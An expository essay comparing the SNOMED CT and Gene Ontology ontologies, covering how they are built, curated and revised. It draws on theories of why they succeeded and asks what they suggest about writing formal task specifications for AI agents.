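# SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology: how far hand-encoded knowledge succeeded, and what that means for specifying agent tasks

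## What SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology are

SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology are ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. SNOMED CT covers the content of health records, such as diseases, symptoms, operations and parts of the body. Hospitals store its codes in patients' files so that software can find and count what clinicians recorded. The Gene Ontology covers what genes do in any organism, from bacteria to humans. Biologists use it mostly to interpret experiments that return hundreds of genes, by checking which functions appear in the results more often than expected by chance. People wrote both ontologies largely by hand over decades, and they are among the largest hand-written bodies of formal knowledge still in wide use.

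### An operation on the foot

A single entry shows most of how SNOMED CT works. Agrawal (2018), in *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*, reproduced this one from the January 2018 release:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 40742006 |
| Full name | Tarsometatarsal arthrodesis, transverse, with osteotomy as for flatfoot correction (procedure) |
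| Parents (is-a) | Osteotomy; Tarsometatarsal arthrodesis, transverse |
| One group of attributes | Method: fusion; direct site: tarsometatarsal joint |
| Another group of attributes | Method: osteotomy; direct site: bone |

In this procedure, a surgeon cuts bone and fuses the joints between the midfoot and the long bones of the forefoot, for example to correct a flat foot.

The whole entry describes a concept, which is one unit of meaning with its own permanent identifier. Because this number stands for the meaning, editors can reword a name, add synonyms or translate it without affecting any patient's record. For example, a combined children's vaccine kept its identifier when editors lengthened its name to just over 255 characters. According to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), on its download page *SNOMED CT International Edition*, they made this change a month after the limit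 on a name rose from 255 characters to 4,096 in July 2026.

Editors retire a concept when they find that it duplicates another or has no clear meaning. They withdraw it from use but keep its identifier so that old records stay readable. This is called inactivation in SNOMED CT and obsoletion in the Gene Ontology. By December 2025, SNOMED CT's editors had retired 38,888 concepts as duplicates and 32,800 as ambiguous (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026, *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*).

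The two parents in the table are is-a relations. An is-a relation means that everything of one kind is also of another, broader kind, so every operation coded 40742006 is also an osteotomy, a cutting of bone. A researcher who searches a hospital database for all osteotomies gets these patients too, although nobody entered a separate code for osteotomy in their files. When a parent is missing, the search omits patients without warning. Agrawal found an example in the repair of omphalocele, a birth defect in which abdominal organs protrude at the navel and which surgeons may repair in stages. The first-stage operation had "First stage of staged operation" as a parent, but the second-stage operation had no matching parent. A search for patients who had undergone a later stage of any staged operation would therefore have missed these children, even if all their records were coded correctly.

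The remaining rows hold attributes, which distinguish this operation from others under the same parents. A program called a reasoner also uses them to derive the relations that follow logically from the definitions people have written. SNOMED CT therefore has stated relations, which an author wrote, and inferred relations, which the reasoner derived.

### A function, and the genes that have it

Concepts in the Gene Ontology are called terms. One is GO:0003700, "DNA-binding transcription factor activity", which is roughly the work of a protein that attaches to particular stretches of DNA and increases or decreases the reading of genes. The Gene Ontology Consortium, the group of databases and research teams behind the ontology, uses this term as an example in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (2025). The term has "transcription regulator activity" as its parent, through the same kind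 of is-a relation that SNOMED CT uses.

Gene Ontology terms fall into three groups. A molecular function is something a single gene product (usually a protein) can do. A cellular component is a place in the cell where the gene product acts. A biological process is the larger programme that the function contributes to, such as copying the cell's DNA. Processes and components also have part-of relations, so curators can break a pathway into steps or a structure into pieces.

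This list of terms contains no genes. Facts about genes are recorded separately, in annotations. Each annotation states, with evidence, that a particular gene product has the function a term names. *Changes to Gene Ontology Annotations*, from the fruit-fly research database FlyBase, gives the example of the gene *lmgA*. One annotation places the gene's product in the nucleus, and another records it as part of the anaphase-promoting complex, a cluster of proteins that helps a dividing cell separate its chromosomes. FlyBase used to attach only the terms to the gene. It now also states the relation, "located in" for the nucleus and "part of" for the complex, because being inside something and being a component of it are different claims.

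Curators are trained, usually paid specialists who write or check the content of an ontology or the facts attached to it, and the job can fill a career. The International Society for Biocuration's *2026 Excellence in Biocuration Advanced Career Award Recipient* (2026) honours Steven Marygold, who has spent 20 years at FlyBase as curator, group manager and adviser on names, and whose work there included a multi-year project on the annotation of enzymes. Not every contributor is a professional. Gene Ontology's *Annotation contributors* lists an annotation competition for teams of undergraduates alongside the databases for thale cress and the yeast *Candida*.

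SNOMED CT has no annotation layer of its own. Its nearest equivalent is the patient's record, where a doctor or clinical coder picks a concept to describe the case. So the Gene Ontology Consortium can review both its terms and the facts recorded with them, while SNOMED CT's editors control only the terms, not which ones hospital staff choose.

### Where they came from

SNOMED CT began a generation before the Gene Ontology. The College of American Pathologists published a Systematized Nomenclature of Pathology in 1965 and widened it in 1975 into the Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine (SNOMED). As Agrawal recounts, new versions followed in 1979, 1993 and 2000. The 2000 version, SNOMED RT, then merged with Clinical Terms Version 3, the British National Health Service's vocabulary, to form SNOMED CT, which was first released in 2002.

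Australia, Canada, Denmark, Lithuania, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States founded an international body in 2007 to own and maintain the terminology. It now trades as SNOMED International. Its *Members* reports 54 members, mostly arms of national governments, and more than 50,000 licences issued to individuals and organisations. The members approve the body's budget and strategy.

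The Gene Ontology started in 1998 with a narrower and more practical problem. The databases for the fruit fly, baker's yeast and the mouse used different words to describe gene function, so it was hard to tell whether a fly gene and a mouse gene did the same job. Their curators agreed on a shared vocabulary, and databases for other organisms joined. For many years, the ontology grew as curators reading papers found experimental results it had no term for and requested new ones. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes a shift over the past five years towards reviewing whole branches from the top and removing terms that are imprecise, redundant or rarely used.

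### How large they are

In December 2025, the international edition of SNOMED CT contained over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million names and other descriptions, and 1.33 million relationships, according to Lee and colleagues. A new edition comes out every month. The latest, for November 2026, is dated 30 October.

The Gene Ontology has about a tenth as many concepts, and the number is falling. There were 39,906 terms in July 2025. The two most recent counts come from Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) and from a notice to users about the June release, Gene Ontology's *Important* (2026):

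| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 38,560 | 38,263 |
| Annotations | 8,883,119 | 14,736,040 |
| Gene products | 1,703,116 | 1,750,636 |
| Species | 5,557 | 171 |

The likeliest explanation for the drop in the last row is that the release now covers a fixed list of organisms, so thousands of other species are no longer counted. It is almost certainly not a collapse in annotation. The June notice gives no reason for the drop, but it says the project has reorganised its annotation files by species, splitting files that used to mix several. Gene Ontology's *GO Annotation Downloads* lists files for 169 organisms, very close to the 171 in the count. Annotations for many more organisms exist elsewhere. Gene Ontology's *Download annotations*, an older guide, directs users to the protein database UniProt for about 20,000 complete sets of an organism's proteins. The number of gene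 products hardly changed between March and June, which is also consistent with the missing species having only a few annotated genes each.

The Gene Ontology's count of 14.7 million annotations includes a rise of nearly six million in three months, which is too fast for curators to have produced by reading papers. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* counts 1,135,364 annotations with direct experimental support in July 2025, drawn from over 185,000 publications and excluding simple reports that one protein binds another. That figure had taken almost three years to rise from 996,903. Most of the 14.7 million must therefore rest on indirect evidence, much of it produced by programs that apply a finding about one gene to its relatives, under rules that people wrote and in some cases with a curator's review. Each annotation has a code for its type of evidence, so users can distinguish direct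 from indirect support. The figure of about one million is the better starting point for estimating how much people have encoded by hand from experiments.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, found that writing the program was usually easier than putting what experts knew into statements exact enough for it to use. They called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and the usual example is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. Experts can often recognise a case at a glance without being able to write the rule that distinguishes it from similar cases. When they do write a rule, exceptions turn up, and somebody has to repair everything that relied on the first version.

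A recent revision of the Gene Ontology shows the difficulty on a small scale. Histones are the proteins around which DNA winds, and cells put chemical marks on them that affect which genes are active. The ontology had terms such as "methylated histone binding" for proteins that attach to a marked histone. These terms were accurate enough, but they left out what biologists cared about, which was whether a protein adds the mark, removes it or recognises it. Any specialist could have explained that distinction in a short conversation. To encode it, the consortium replaced the terms with separate "writer", "eraser" and "reader" activities, and curators then had to review more than 2,000 existing annotations by hand.

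*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes an early evaluation in which language models wrote some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the consortium has used a newer system to research and create terms. But the evaluation does show that once models could draft definitions in seconds, the scarce skill was telling a correct definition from a nearly correct one.

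### Why the question arises for agents

That newer system is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a given goal. It plans the work, uses software tools, and runs a validation program on its changes. The validation program can catch a malformed entry, but it can't determine whether a new term is a good one. Writing a term is an open-ended task, like writing a report or planning a project, because nobody can list all the acceptable results in advance.

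To train or check an agent on such work, people need a task specification: a written statement, formal or partly formal, of what counts as doing the task successfully. Suppose the task is to write a research report *r*, and one requirement is that every claim has a reliable source behind it. In logical notation:

∀c [ claim(c, r) → ∃s ( reliable(s) ∧ supports(s, c) ) ]

The requirement that every claim in an agent's report have a reliable source that supports it can be written in one line of logic. Nearly all the work is in defining the predicates "claim", "reliable" and "supports" so that each comes out true or false of whatever the agent produces. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a company's account of its own product is reliable, and whether a source supports a claim if it supports only a weaker version of it. They also have to write these decisions down so that others apply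 them the same way, and revise them when a new kind of case comes along. Curators have done this work at scale for decades in SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology, so their record is a natural place to look before anyone attempts the same for agents' work.

### Four things "success" can mean

Both ontologies can reasonably be called successes, but "success" here can mean at least four different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

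Size is the easiest property of an ontology to measure and probably the least informative. In roughly the three years to July 2025, the Gene Ontology Consortium added 768 terms and retired 4,173, and it considers the smaller ontology better.

A resource is in use when people and systems rely on it. SNOMED CT is used in over 80 countries, though some of the demand came from governments. The United States made it one of the requirements in a programme that paid for the adoption of electronic health records. A hospital may also use the codes as a list, without using the relations between them.

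Accuracy depends on whether the statements are true, both the general ones in the ontology and the particular ones that curators and clinicians make with it. Heavy use may reveal errors, but it does not by itself correct them.

Support for automated inference means that a program can draw correct further conclusions from what people wrote. True statements are not enough for this, because a gap can do as much damage as a mistake. One missing parent for the second-stage omphalocele repair was enough to make the search miss those patients, even if everything recorded about the procedure was true.

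## Two accounts of why they lasted

Most ontologies never find users outside the group that built them. Bada, Stevens, Goble and colleagues (2004) began from that observation in *A short study on the success of the Gene Ontology* and asked why this ontology had spread through biology. Researchers have since given two broad answers, called here the maintenance account and the naming account. On the maintenance account, formal knowledge can grow very large and stay useful as long as a community keeps correcting it. On the naming account, people adopted an agreed set of names with stable codes, and the logical statements attached to those names are thin or little used. Which account is right affects whether a new community that followed the same method could expect a rich body of usable knowledge or only a good shared vocabulary.

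### Writers who were also users

Ashburner and colleagues introduced the Gene Ontology in *Nature Genetics* in 2000. *The Goals of the Gene Ontology Consortium*, a statement from 2001, opens with practical aims. The members wanted to compile a structured vocabulary for the parts of molecular biology that living things share, use it to describe the contents of their own databases, and provide tools for searching it. Because they intended to use the vocabulary in their own databases, the people who wrote the terms were also the first to depend on them.

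*The Saccharomyces Genome Database* (Cherry, Sherlock and Engel, 2026), a history of the yeast database by its own staff, describes how curators from the fly, mouse and yeast databases argued over definitions in conference calls, then tried the terms on the genes of their own organisms. By 2000, the yeast curators had attached terms to 1,700 genes. If a definition suited flies but not yeast, someone who could change it found the problem early.

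The yeast database also hired scientists with doctorates as full-time curators, and many stayed for 10 to 20 years. One might become the specialist on how cells build ribosomes and another on the control of the cell cycle. The curator reading a new paper therefore already knew what researchers in the field had established and where they disagreed.

Bada and colleagues attribute the Gene Ontology's success to seven characteristics: community involvement, clear goals, limited scope, a simple and intuitive structure, continuous evolution, active curation and early use. They particularly emphasize that biologists wrote the terms. In a passage that Durusau (2012) reproduced in *The “O” Word (Ontology) Isn’t Enough*, they argue that biologists accepted the ontology partly because other biologists had made it. Having biologists write it also spared computer scientists the enormous job of learning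 the biology first. The biologists sometimes disagreed, but they had a procedure for reaching consensus.

The seven characteristics are insiders' judgements, since the paper's nine authors include Michael Ashburner, Judith Blake and Michael Cherry, whose conversations in the late 1990s started the project. Yet none of the seven calls for powerful logic, and the closest, the simple structure, is if anything a reason to avoid it.

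### Twelve requirements for medical vocabularies

Medical researchers arrived at similar ideas by studying vocabularies that had disappointed their users. When hospital system builders rejected a vocabulary, they tended to complain that it lacked the terms they needed. Developers responded by adding terms, and the builders remained lukewarm. In 1998, Cimino, in *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, drew together twelve requirements from a decade of research on what was going wrong. These are the main ones:

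| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| One meaning per concept | "MI" cannot be a concept, because it could mean myocardial infarction (a heart attack), mitral insufficiency (a leaking heart valve) or medical informatics |
| Permanent meaning | Editors may rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker", but they may not rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C" |
| Identifiers that carry no meaning | If 1280 is the code for a kind of 1200, editors cannot move the concept elsewhere without breaking the code |
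| More than one parent | Hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure in people with severe liver disease, belongs under both liver disease and kidney disease |
| Formal definitions | Pneumococcal pneumonia is a pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* |
| No "not elsewhere classified" | A catch-all concept covers whatever the list omits, so its meaning shrinks each time editors add a more specific concept |
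| Several levels of detail | A general practitioner may want "diabetes mellitus" where a specialist wants "insulin-dependent type II diabetes mellitus" |
| Recognised redundancy | One search should find both patients coded "pneumonia" plus "left lower lobe" and patients coded with a later, single concept for the same thing |

Doctors once used "non-A-non-B hepatitis" for hepatitis that seemed to come from neither of the two viruses they could test for. Many of those patients probably had what is now called hepatitis C, but nobody can infer that a particular patient from 1980 did. Renaming the concept "hepatitis C" would turn an uncertain diagnosis into a definite one in every old record that uses it. The safe course is to retire the old concept and create a new one for hepatitis C.

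Most of the twelve requirements are meant to keep old records usable while the vocabulary and medicine change. The main exception is formal definitions, which Cimino wanted partly because a program could use them to help maintain the vocabulary and partly because they make redundancy easier to detect. For example, if the definition of "left lower lobe pneumonia" mentions both pneumonia and the lobe, software can match it to the older coding that recorded the two separately.

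Cimino's list of requirements still shapes SNOMED CT. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a page for training authors that follows the January 2026 editorial guide, goes through them in turn. SNOMED CT does not allow "not elsewhere classified" codes or changes to a code's meaning, but its authors supply formal definitions only "when possible". The page is vaguest about context, which Cimino also wanted vocabularies to represent. The code for a heart attack, for example, means something different in a patient's diagnosis than in a note on family history. On context, the page offers little more than advice to evaluate SNOMED CT's role as standards for patient records develop.

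### How curators revise a term

On the maintenance account, mistakes and gaps are routine, so an ontology's quality depends on how well people repair it. *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli, Diehl and colleagues, 2011) identified five circumstances in which curators changed the Gene Ontology's biological content.

Adding a term sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. Curators had placed "serotonin secretion" under "neurotransmitter secretion" because they were thinking of its role in carrying signals between nerve cells. Serotonin also takes part in inflammation, where it acts on other kinds of cell. When somebody added a term for its release during inflammation, the ontology implied that this was also nerve signalling. The curators moved the general term out from under "neurotransmitter secretion" and created a separate one for neurotransmission.

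Other changes come from widening the scope. Early versions used a single term, "cytolysis", both for a parasite bursting its host's cell and for a host bursting its own infected cell, which are opposite events from the host's point of view. In 2004, specialists in microbes that live on plants joined the curators to write roughly 450 terms for such interactions. By 2011, that branch had more than 1,300 terms.

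Research communities may also use one word for different things. Zoologists used "gametogenesis" for the making of eggs and sperm, while botanists used it for the making of a gametophyte, the stage in a plant's life cycle that later produces those cells. The curators clarified the existing definition and gave the botanists a separate term, "gametophyte development".

A discovery can make a definition false. The Gene Ontology once defined the cytoskeleton, a cell's internal framework, as belonging to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus. After researchers found cytoskeletons in bacteria, the curators deleted the word "eukaryotic".

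The largest revisions concern the relations. Early curators used "part of" loosely, applying it both to a complex found only in the nucleus and to one also found outside it. They later restricted the relation to cases where every instance of the part belongs to some instance of the whole. Such a change takes a lot of work because it can affect every branch of the ontology.

Evidence could settle some of these cases but not others. The ontology classed the conoid, a structure in certain parasites, as a microtubule, a common kind of protein fibre. The curators removed that classification after an experiment showed that the conoid's fibres have a different structure. No experiment could have shown whether zoologists or botanists were using "gametogenesis" correctly. The curators ended that dispute by giving each group its own term, which is possible only when a vocabulary can include both meanings.

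Leonelli and colleagues conclude that this work needs people trained in both computing and biology, and that even small changes take time because the judgements are difficult. The volume of changes is still considerable. *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve*, a review of the ontology's use in the protein database UniProt, describes daily public releases of revisions and additions to the ontology. It also warns against assuming that every removed annotation was wrong, since curators remove annotations for other reasons too.

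In 2007, Barry Smith and colleagues proposed extending the approach to a family of ontologies called the OBO Foundry (for Open Biomedical Ontologies). Developers who join agree to publish their ontologies openly, define terms in words, use relations in agreed senses, and divide up the subject matter so that their ontologies don't overlap. The Gene Ontology, for example, takes its terms for chemicals, cell types and anatomy from outside ontologies. Carbon, Douglass and colleagues (2020), in *The Gene Ontology resource*, report that this makes upkeep easier and leaves each subject to people who know it. When the editors of the Cell Ontology restricted "leukocyte" (white blood cell) to vertebrates, the restriction also came to apply to the Gene Ontology's terms about the development of these cells.

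### What an ontology can state about hepatitis

The naming account starts from a limit on what an ontology can express. Schulz, Boeker and colleagues (2009) argue in *Strengths and limitations of formal ontologies in the biomedical domain* that an ontology can state only what is true of every member of a kind. Most useful medical knowledge is about what is typical, probable, or true only in certain circumstances.

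Hepatitis is their main example. Its definition fits an ontology perfectly: it is an inflammatory disease located in a liver. In logical notation:

∀x [ hepatitis(x) ↔ inflammatory_disease(x) ∧ ∃y ( liver(y) ∧ located_in(x, y) ) ]

The double arrow means that every case of hepatitis is an inflammatory disease in some liver, and every inflammatory disease in a liver is a case of hepatitis. A concept is fully defined if its conditions are sufficient for membership, as these are. A concept is primitive if its authors have written only necessary conditions, which every member meets but some non-members may meet too.

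Now suppose an author wants to add that hepatitis usually comes with a fever. The author might invent a relation called "normally has symptom":

∀x [ hepatitis(x) ↔ inflammatory_disease(x) ∧ ∃y ( liver(y) ∧ located_in(x, y) ) ∧ ∃z ( fever(z) ∧ normally_has_symptom(x, z) ) ]

A human reader understands this as intended. But "normally" is only part of the relation's name and has no effect on the logic, so the formula requires a fever in every case. This requirement also breaks the original definition, because a reasoner can no longer infer hepatitis from an inflamed liver unless a fever is also recorded.

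Other facts about the disease fail to fit for different reasons. Its French name, *hépatite*, is a fact about language and belongs in a dictionary, while a particular patient's diagnosis is a fact about an individual and belongs in a record. How common a disease is depends on a population, as Schulz and colleagues show with diabetes. In 2000, 2.8% of the world's people had diabetes, but no single case of diabetes has a prevalence. If an author writes "diabetes is a frequent disease" as an is-a relation, every kind of diabetes inherits the description. The reasoner then infers that diabetes caused by malnutrition is a frequent disease, which does not follow from diabetes being frequent overall.

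Facts that depend on circumstances are harder still. High blood pressure makes a brain aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) more likely to burst, but only under certain conditions, and simply calling it a risk factor leaves those conditions out. Developers on a European aneurysm research project therefore kept such facts in a separate store, outside the ontology.

Authors who ignore the limit produce statements they did not intend. In the version of SNOMED CT that Schulz and colleagues examined, the concept for a planned biopsy was related to the concept "biopsy". Logically, this meant that an actual biopsy exists for every planned one, although patients cancel and doctors change their minds. A correct version would state that any procedure that carries out the plan is a biopsy, but this requires a more expressive logic, which was too slow for an ontology of SNOMED CT's size. Four years later,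 *Formal ontologies in biomedical knowledge representation* (2013) described the same habit of using ontology languages for statements that do not belong in an ontology.

Negation causes similar trouble. Schulz and colleagues point to work by Werner Ceusters and others on phrases such as "concussion of the brain without loss of consciousness". Doctors need the phrase, but "without" requires logic that takes a lot of computation, and specialists struggle to agree on exactly what it covers. Ceusters, Smith and Flanagan had argued in a 2003 paper that description logics, the family of logics behind SNOMED CT's definitions, "are not enough".

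### How much knowledge falls outside

To show how much the limit excludes, Schulz and colleagues sorted 26 simple medical and biological statements by kind. They judged nine to be ontological, among them "aspirin is a salicylate" and "a cell has a cell membrane". Three were about words and one was about an individual. The remaining 13 were background knowledge, such as "aspirin prevents heart attacks", "smoking causes cancer" and "diclofenac has the side effect of gastrointestinal bleeding". One of these 13 could also be classed as a statement about individuals.

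The authors chose the statements to illustrate their categories, so the proportions are not an estimate for medicine as a whole. They also made a sorting mistake that helps their case. They list "a hand has a thumb" as ontological, although earlier in the paper they use it as an example of something only normally true, since people lose thumbs. It is universally true only if "hand" means an anatomically normal hand. If specialists can misclassify a statement in a list of 26, people encoding several hundred thousand concepts will also make such mistakes.

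Schulz and colleagues quote Alan Rector, who led early work on logic-based medical terminology, as saying that there are "very few interesting items of knowledge that are truly ontological". Rector and colleagues still argued for allowing richer and slower forms of logic, so that authors could state more of what they know. Schulz and colleagues think that most of what an expert knows and a novice doesn't is background knowledge, which belongs in a textbook rather than a dictionary.

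This argument concerns the limits of what an ontology can hold. It does not establish that people ignore the knowledge within those limits. Schulz and colleagues call the basic truths in an ontology indispensable because other kinds of reasoning need them as a foundation. The two accounts also do not come from opposing camps, since Barry Smith, who proposed the OBO Foundry's shared rules, is one of the paper's four authors.

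Defenders of the maintenance account can also reply that they never meant to put everything into the ontology. Cimino had already separated definitional knowledge from assertional knowledge. The definition of pneumococcal pneumonia includes its cause, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, while its treatment with penicillin is assertional knowledge. Fung and Bodenreider make the same distinction in *Knowledge Representation and Ontologies*, but add that the different kinds of resource are not sharply distinct in practice.

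Cimino discusses a deeper objection made earlier by Marsden Blois, a physician who studied medical information. A proton has an exact definition, but Blois thought that doctors identify a condition such as a heart attack by signs that may or may not be present, such as chest pain. In that case even the definition would state only what is typical. Cimino answered that "heart attack" means a particular disease process at a particular site in the body, whatever signs a patient shows. This answer works where medicine understands the mechanism, but less well for hepatorenal syndrome, which Cimino could define only by the circumstances in which it occurs.

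The objection is weaker in molecular biology. Two molecules of the same protein are far more alike than two patients with the same disease, so statements that hold for every instance are easier to find. Schulz and colleagues note that most of UniProt consists of such statements, though few people call it an ontology. They also accept that the Gene Ontology shows how well a fairly simple logic can work.

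Even so, the Gene Ontology's curators have had to keep typical and contextual knowledge out. ChEBI, a separate ontology of chemicals, records roles that a substance may have, such as "drug" or "hormone". ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, can count as a drug in some settings. Carbon and colleagues recount that the reasoner therefore derived that "ATP binding" was a kind of "drug binding", which wrongly treated every protein that uses ATP as responding to a medicine. The consortium made its ontology more accurate by no longer drawing inferences from these roles.

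Some of the knowledge the consortium removes from the ontology is still recorded formally elsewhere. It has retired combined terms such as "histone H4 acetylation involved in response to DNA damage stimulus", and curators now build such statements from separate annotations, in models that show which gene product's activity affects which other activity, and where in the cell. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports 1,571 of these pathway models as of July 2025, nearly five times as many as three years earlier. Because this formal knowledge about context is growing, the naming account cannot fully explain why the Gene Ontology has lasted. The count does not show whether many biologists use the models.

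### Seven candidate conditions

Together, the two accounts suggest seven conditions that may have made the success possible. Successful cases alone cannot show that any of these conditions is necessary, because that would require comparable projects that lacked the condition and failed.

1. Bounded scope. The Gene Ontology's founders limited themselves to what gene products do. SNOMED CT's scope is vast, so the boundary need not be narrow, but editors must be able to tell what lies outside it.

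2. Permanent identifiers. Records made decades apart stay comparable only if a code never acquires a new meaning.

3. Meaning kept apart from wording. Editors can then reword names safely, and two groups that use one word differently can each have a concept of their own.

4. Paid editors. Knowing which discoveries should change a definition takes years of experience, and volunteers seldom stay that long.

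5. A route for change requests. Users meet errors and gaps in their daily work, so they need a way to report them to somebody with the authority to make the change.

6. Early use by the people who write it. This was central to the Gene Ontology, whose curators annotated genes with their own terms from the start. It fits SNOMED CT less well, because doctors and clinical coders do most of the recording. It may therefore speed up improvement without being essential.

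7. An outside fact that can settle disputes. A check by Gene Ontology curators once turned up a hormone, Pdgfb, with annotations to two processes that hardly any protein shares. They reread the original paper and found that the experimenters had measured DNA synthesis only as a sign that cells were growing. The hormone played no part in copying DNA, so the annotation was wrong, whatever anyone's opinion of it had been.

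The naming account depends mainly on the second and third conditions, plus enough upkeep to add new names. The other conditions matter more if the aim is a body of true statements that people can keep correcting. The last condition is probably the hardest to reproduce in a new field, because organisation can't supply it, and even in biology it didn't help with "gametogenesis".

### What each account predicts

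The accounts lead to different expectations on four points that researchers can check:

| | Maintenance account | Naming account |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Definitions help editors find mistakes and give users better search results | Most users would lose little if they kept the names, codes and simple hierarchy but dropped the definitions |
| Errors | Error rates fall in areas that people use and review | Errors persist in the definitions, because few users rely on them |
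| Agreement | Experts converge once they have evidence and a procedure, and trained coders choose the same concept | People agree on familiar names but differ over how to define them and which of several similar codes to choose |
| Cost | Upkeep is expensive, but richer content repays it | Names are fairly cheap to maintain, while each further layer of logic costs more than it returns |

Both accounts are consistent with many errors and unending costs, so neither finding would favour one over the other. The location of the errors is more informative. If people use the hierarchy, a missing parent that causes a search to omit patients should attract complaints and be corrected. The faulty definition of a planned biopsy could survive for years if nobody uses a program to reason from it. If organisations with tight budgets keep paying for formal definitions after they have seen what a plain list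 of codes can do, that is evidence that the definitions are worth something to them. If they pay only when a government or a funder requires it, the naming account becomes more plausible.

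## Two views on using the same method for open-ended tasks

Neither account of medicine and biology settles whether the same method could tell agents what counts as a good result. Sceptics think that hand-written categories succeed only where the categories are sharp and the users are trained, and that open-ended tasks usually lack both. Builders think that agents need explicit specifications which people have checked, and that people can now write them. Many of the sceptical arguments are older than today's agents and were about other things, such as web directories and chess programs, so they need some adapting.

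### Where ontologies work

In *Ontology is Overrated*, Clay Shirky (2005) objected to designing categories in advance for every case that might come up. Yahoo's early web directory, for example, placed literature under Humanities and put only a link to it under Entertainment. Google instead let people search for any combination of words, and fewer and fewer people used categories. He thought cataloguers have to guess how their users think and predict the future. Filing a book about Dresden under "East Germany", for instance, assumes that the country will continue to exist.

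Shirky did accept that ontologies work well in some places, and listed nine conditions that help. The first five concern the domain and the last four concern the people. Here is how the two ontologies measure up:

| Condition | SNOMED CT | Gene Ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Small corpus | No: over 378,000 concepts | No: about 38,000 terms and 14.7 million annotations |
| Formal categories | In part: many diseases resist exact definition | Mostly |
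| Stable entities | Mostly, though medical knowledge changes | Mostly, though biological knowledge changes |
| Restricted entities | No: almost anything a clinician might record | Yes: what gene products do, and where |
| Clear edges | Often not | Mostly |
| Expert cataloguers | Yes | Yes |
| Authoritative source of judgement | Yes: SNOMED International | Yes: the consortium |
| Coordinated users | In part: governments can require the codes, but clinicians choose among them | Mostly: the member databases share the vocabulary |
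| Expert users | Yes in medicine, less often in SNOMED CT itself | Yes |

Both ontologies have nearly all the kinds of people Shirky asks for. The Gene Ontology's domain also fits most of his criteria, except for size. SNOMED CT's domain doesn't, yet SNOMED CT has lasted for more than 20 years. Trained people with the authority to settle questions can apparently make up for an untidy domain, although two ontologies that lasted are too few to show how often this happens.

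Shirky's medical example fits this reading. DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, classifies mental illnesses, which rarely have clear boundaries. Shirky thought the manual worked because experts wrote and used it, and because the American Psychiatric Association could decide which symptoms count as which illness. He called this "people infrastructure" and warned that it was very expensive.

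Shirky's conditions about people are harder to meet for agent tasks than the rest of his list. Anyone can give an agent a task, nobody coordinates the people who do, and no authority sets the standard for a task such as planning a birthday party. A company that uses agents for its own work can meet these conditions more easily, because it can train its staff and settle their disputes. Shirky's conditions are therefore a stronger argument against one universal specification than against many local ones.

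### The price of rare concepts

Four years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, all at Google, made an economic case against hand-made semantics in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They pointed out that speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded although they were harder than many other language tasks. This was because people transcribe and translate every day, which leaves huge numbers of examples for a program to learn from. Where experts had to label examples, the work was slow and costly, and the experts found it hard to agree.

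They thought that people had already written the important, easy ontologies, such as those for library catalogues and gene sequences, and that the many rarely used concepts left over cost too much to formalise. Project Halo, which encoded part of a chemistry textbook so that a program could reason with it, had cost $10,000 a page. At that rate, a company would pay $3 million to encode a 300-page staff handbook.

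They also doubted that people would always want to agree. They quoted the computer scientist Tom Gruber's remark that "every ontology is a treaty" among people with a common motive for sharing. The groups that ran the fly, yeast and mouse databases had such a motive. A company that sells agents may instead prefer definitions of success that its own products meet.

The cost argument has weakened since 2009, because language models can draft formal statements very cheaply. Learning from examples is also difficult for open-ended tasks, because few of the millions of existing reports and project plans come with a record of whether they were any good.

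### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but later holds it back, and that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually do better (*The Bitter Lesson*, 2019). The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search rather than human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

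The lesson does not fully apply to task specifications. In chess and Go, researchers discarded human knowledge of how to play well but kept the human definition of winning, and a task specification is a definition of winning. Sutton's more recent remarks are consistent with this distinction. In a September 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he called the reward function "arbitrary". In chess it is to win, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. He also insisted that without a goal, nothing is better or worse than anything else. Somebody therefore has to supply the goal for a research report, because no rulebook defines it.

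Another of Sutton's remarks in the interview supports the sceptics more. He said that new employees become useful by learning what their particular clients and colleagues like, rather than what average people like, and that the world is too big for anyone to build all of that in beforehand. A specification written in advance would miss much of it. He also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

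### Booking a dinner

Any rule about action faces an older problem, which John McCarthy named the "qualification problem" in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. A rule for when someone can cross a river in a rowing boat must require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. However long the list of requirements, somebody can think of another.

McCarthy illustrated the problem with the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, in which six people must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A man given the puzzle suggests walking to a bridge, because nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter. After hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

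SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology mostly avoid this problem because they state what things are. The definition "an osteotomy is a cutting of bone" has no exceptions, unlike the instruction "perform an osteotomy to correct a flat foot", which has many.

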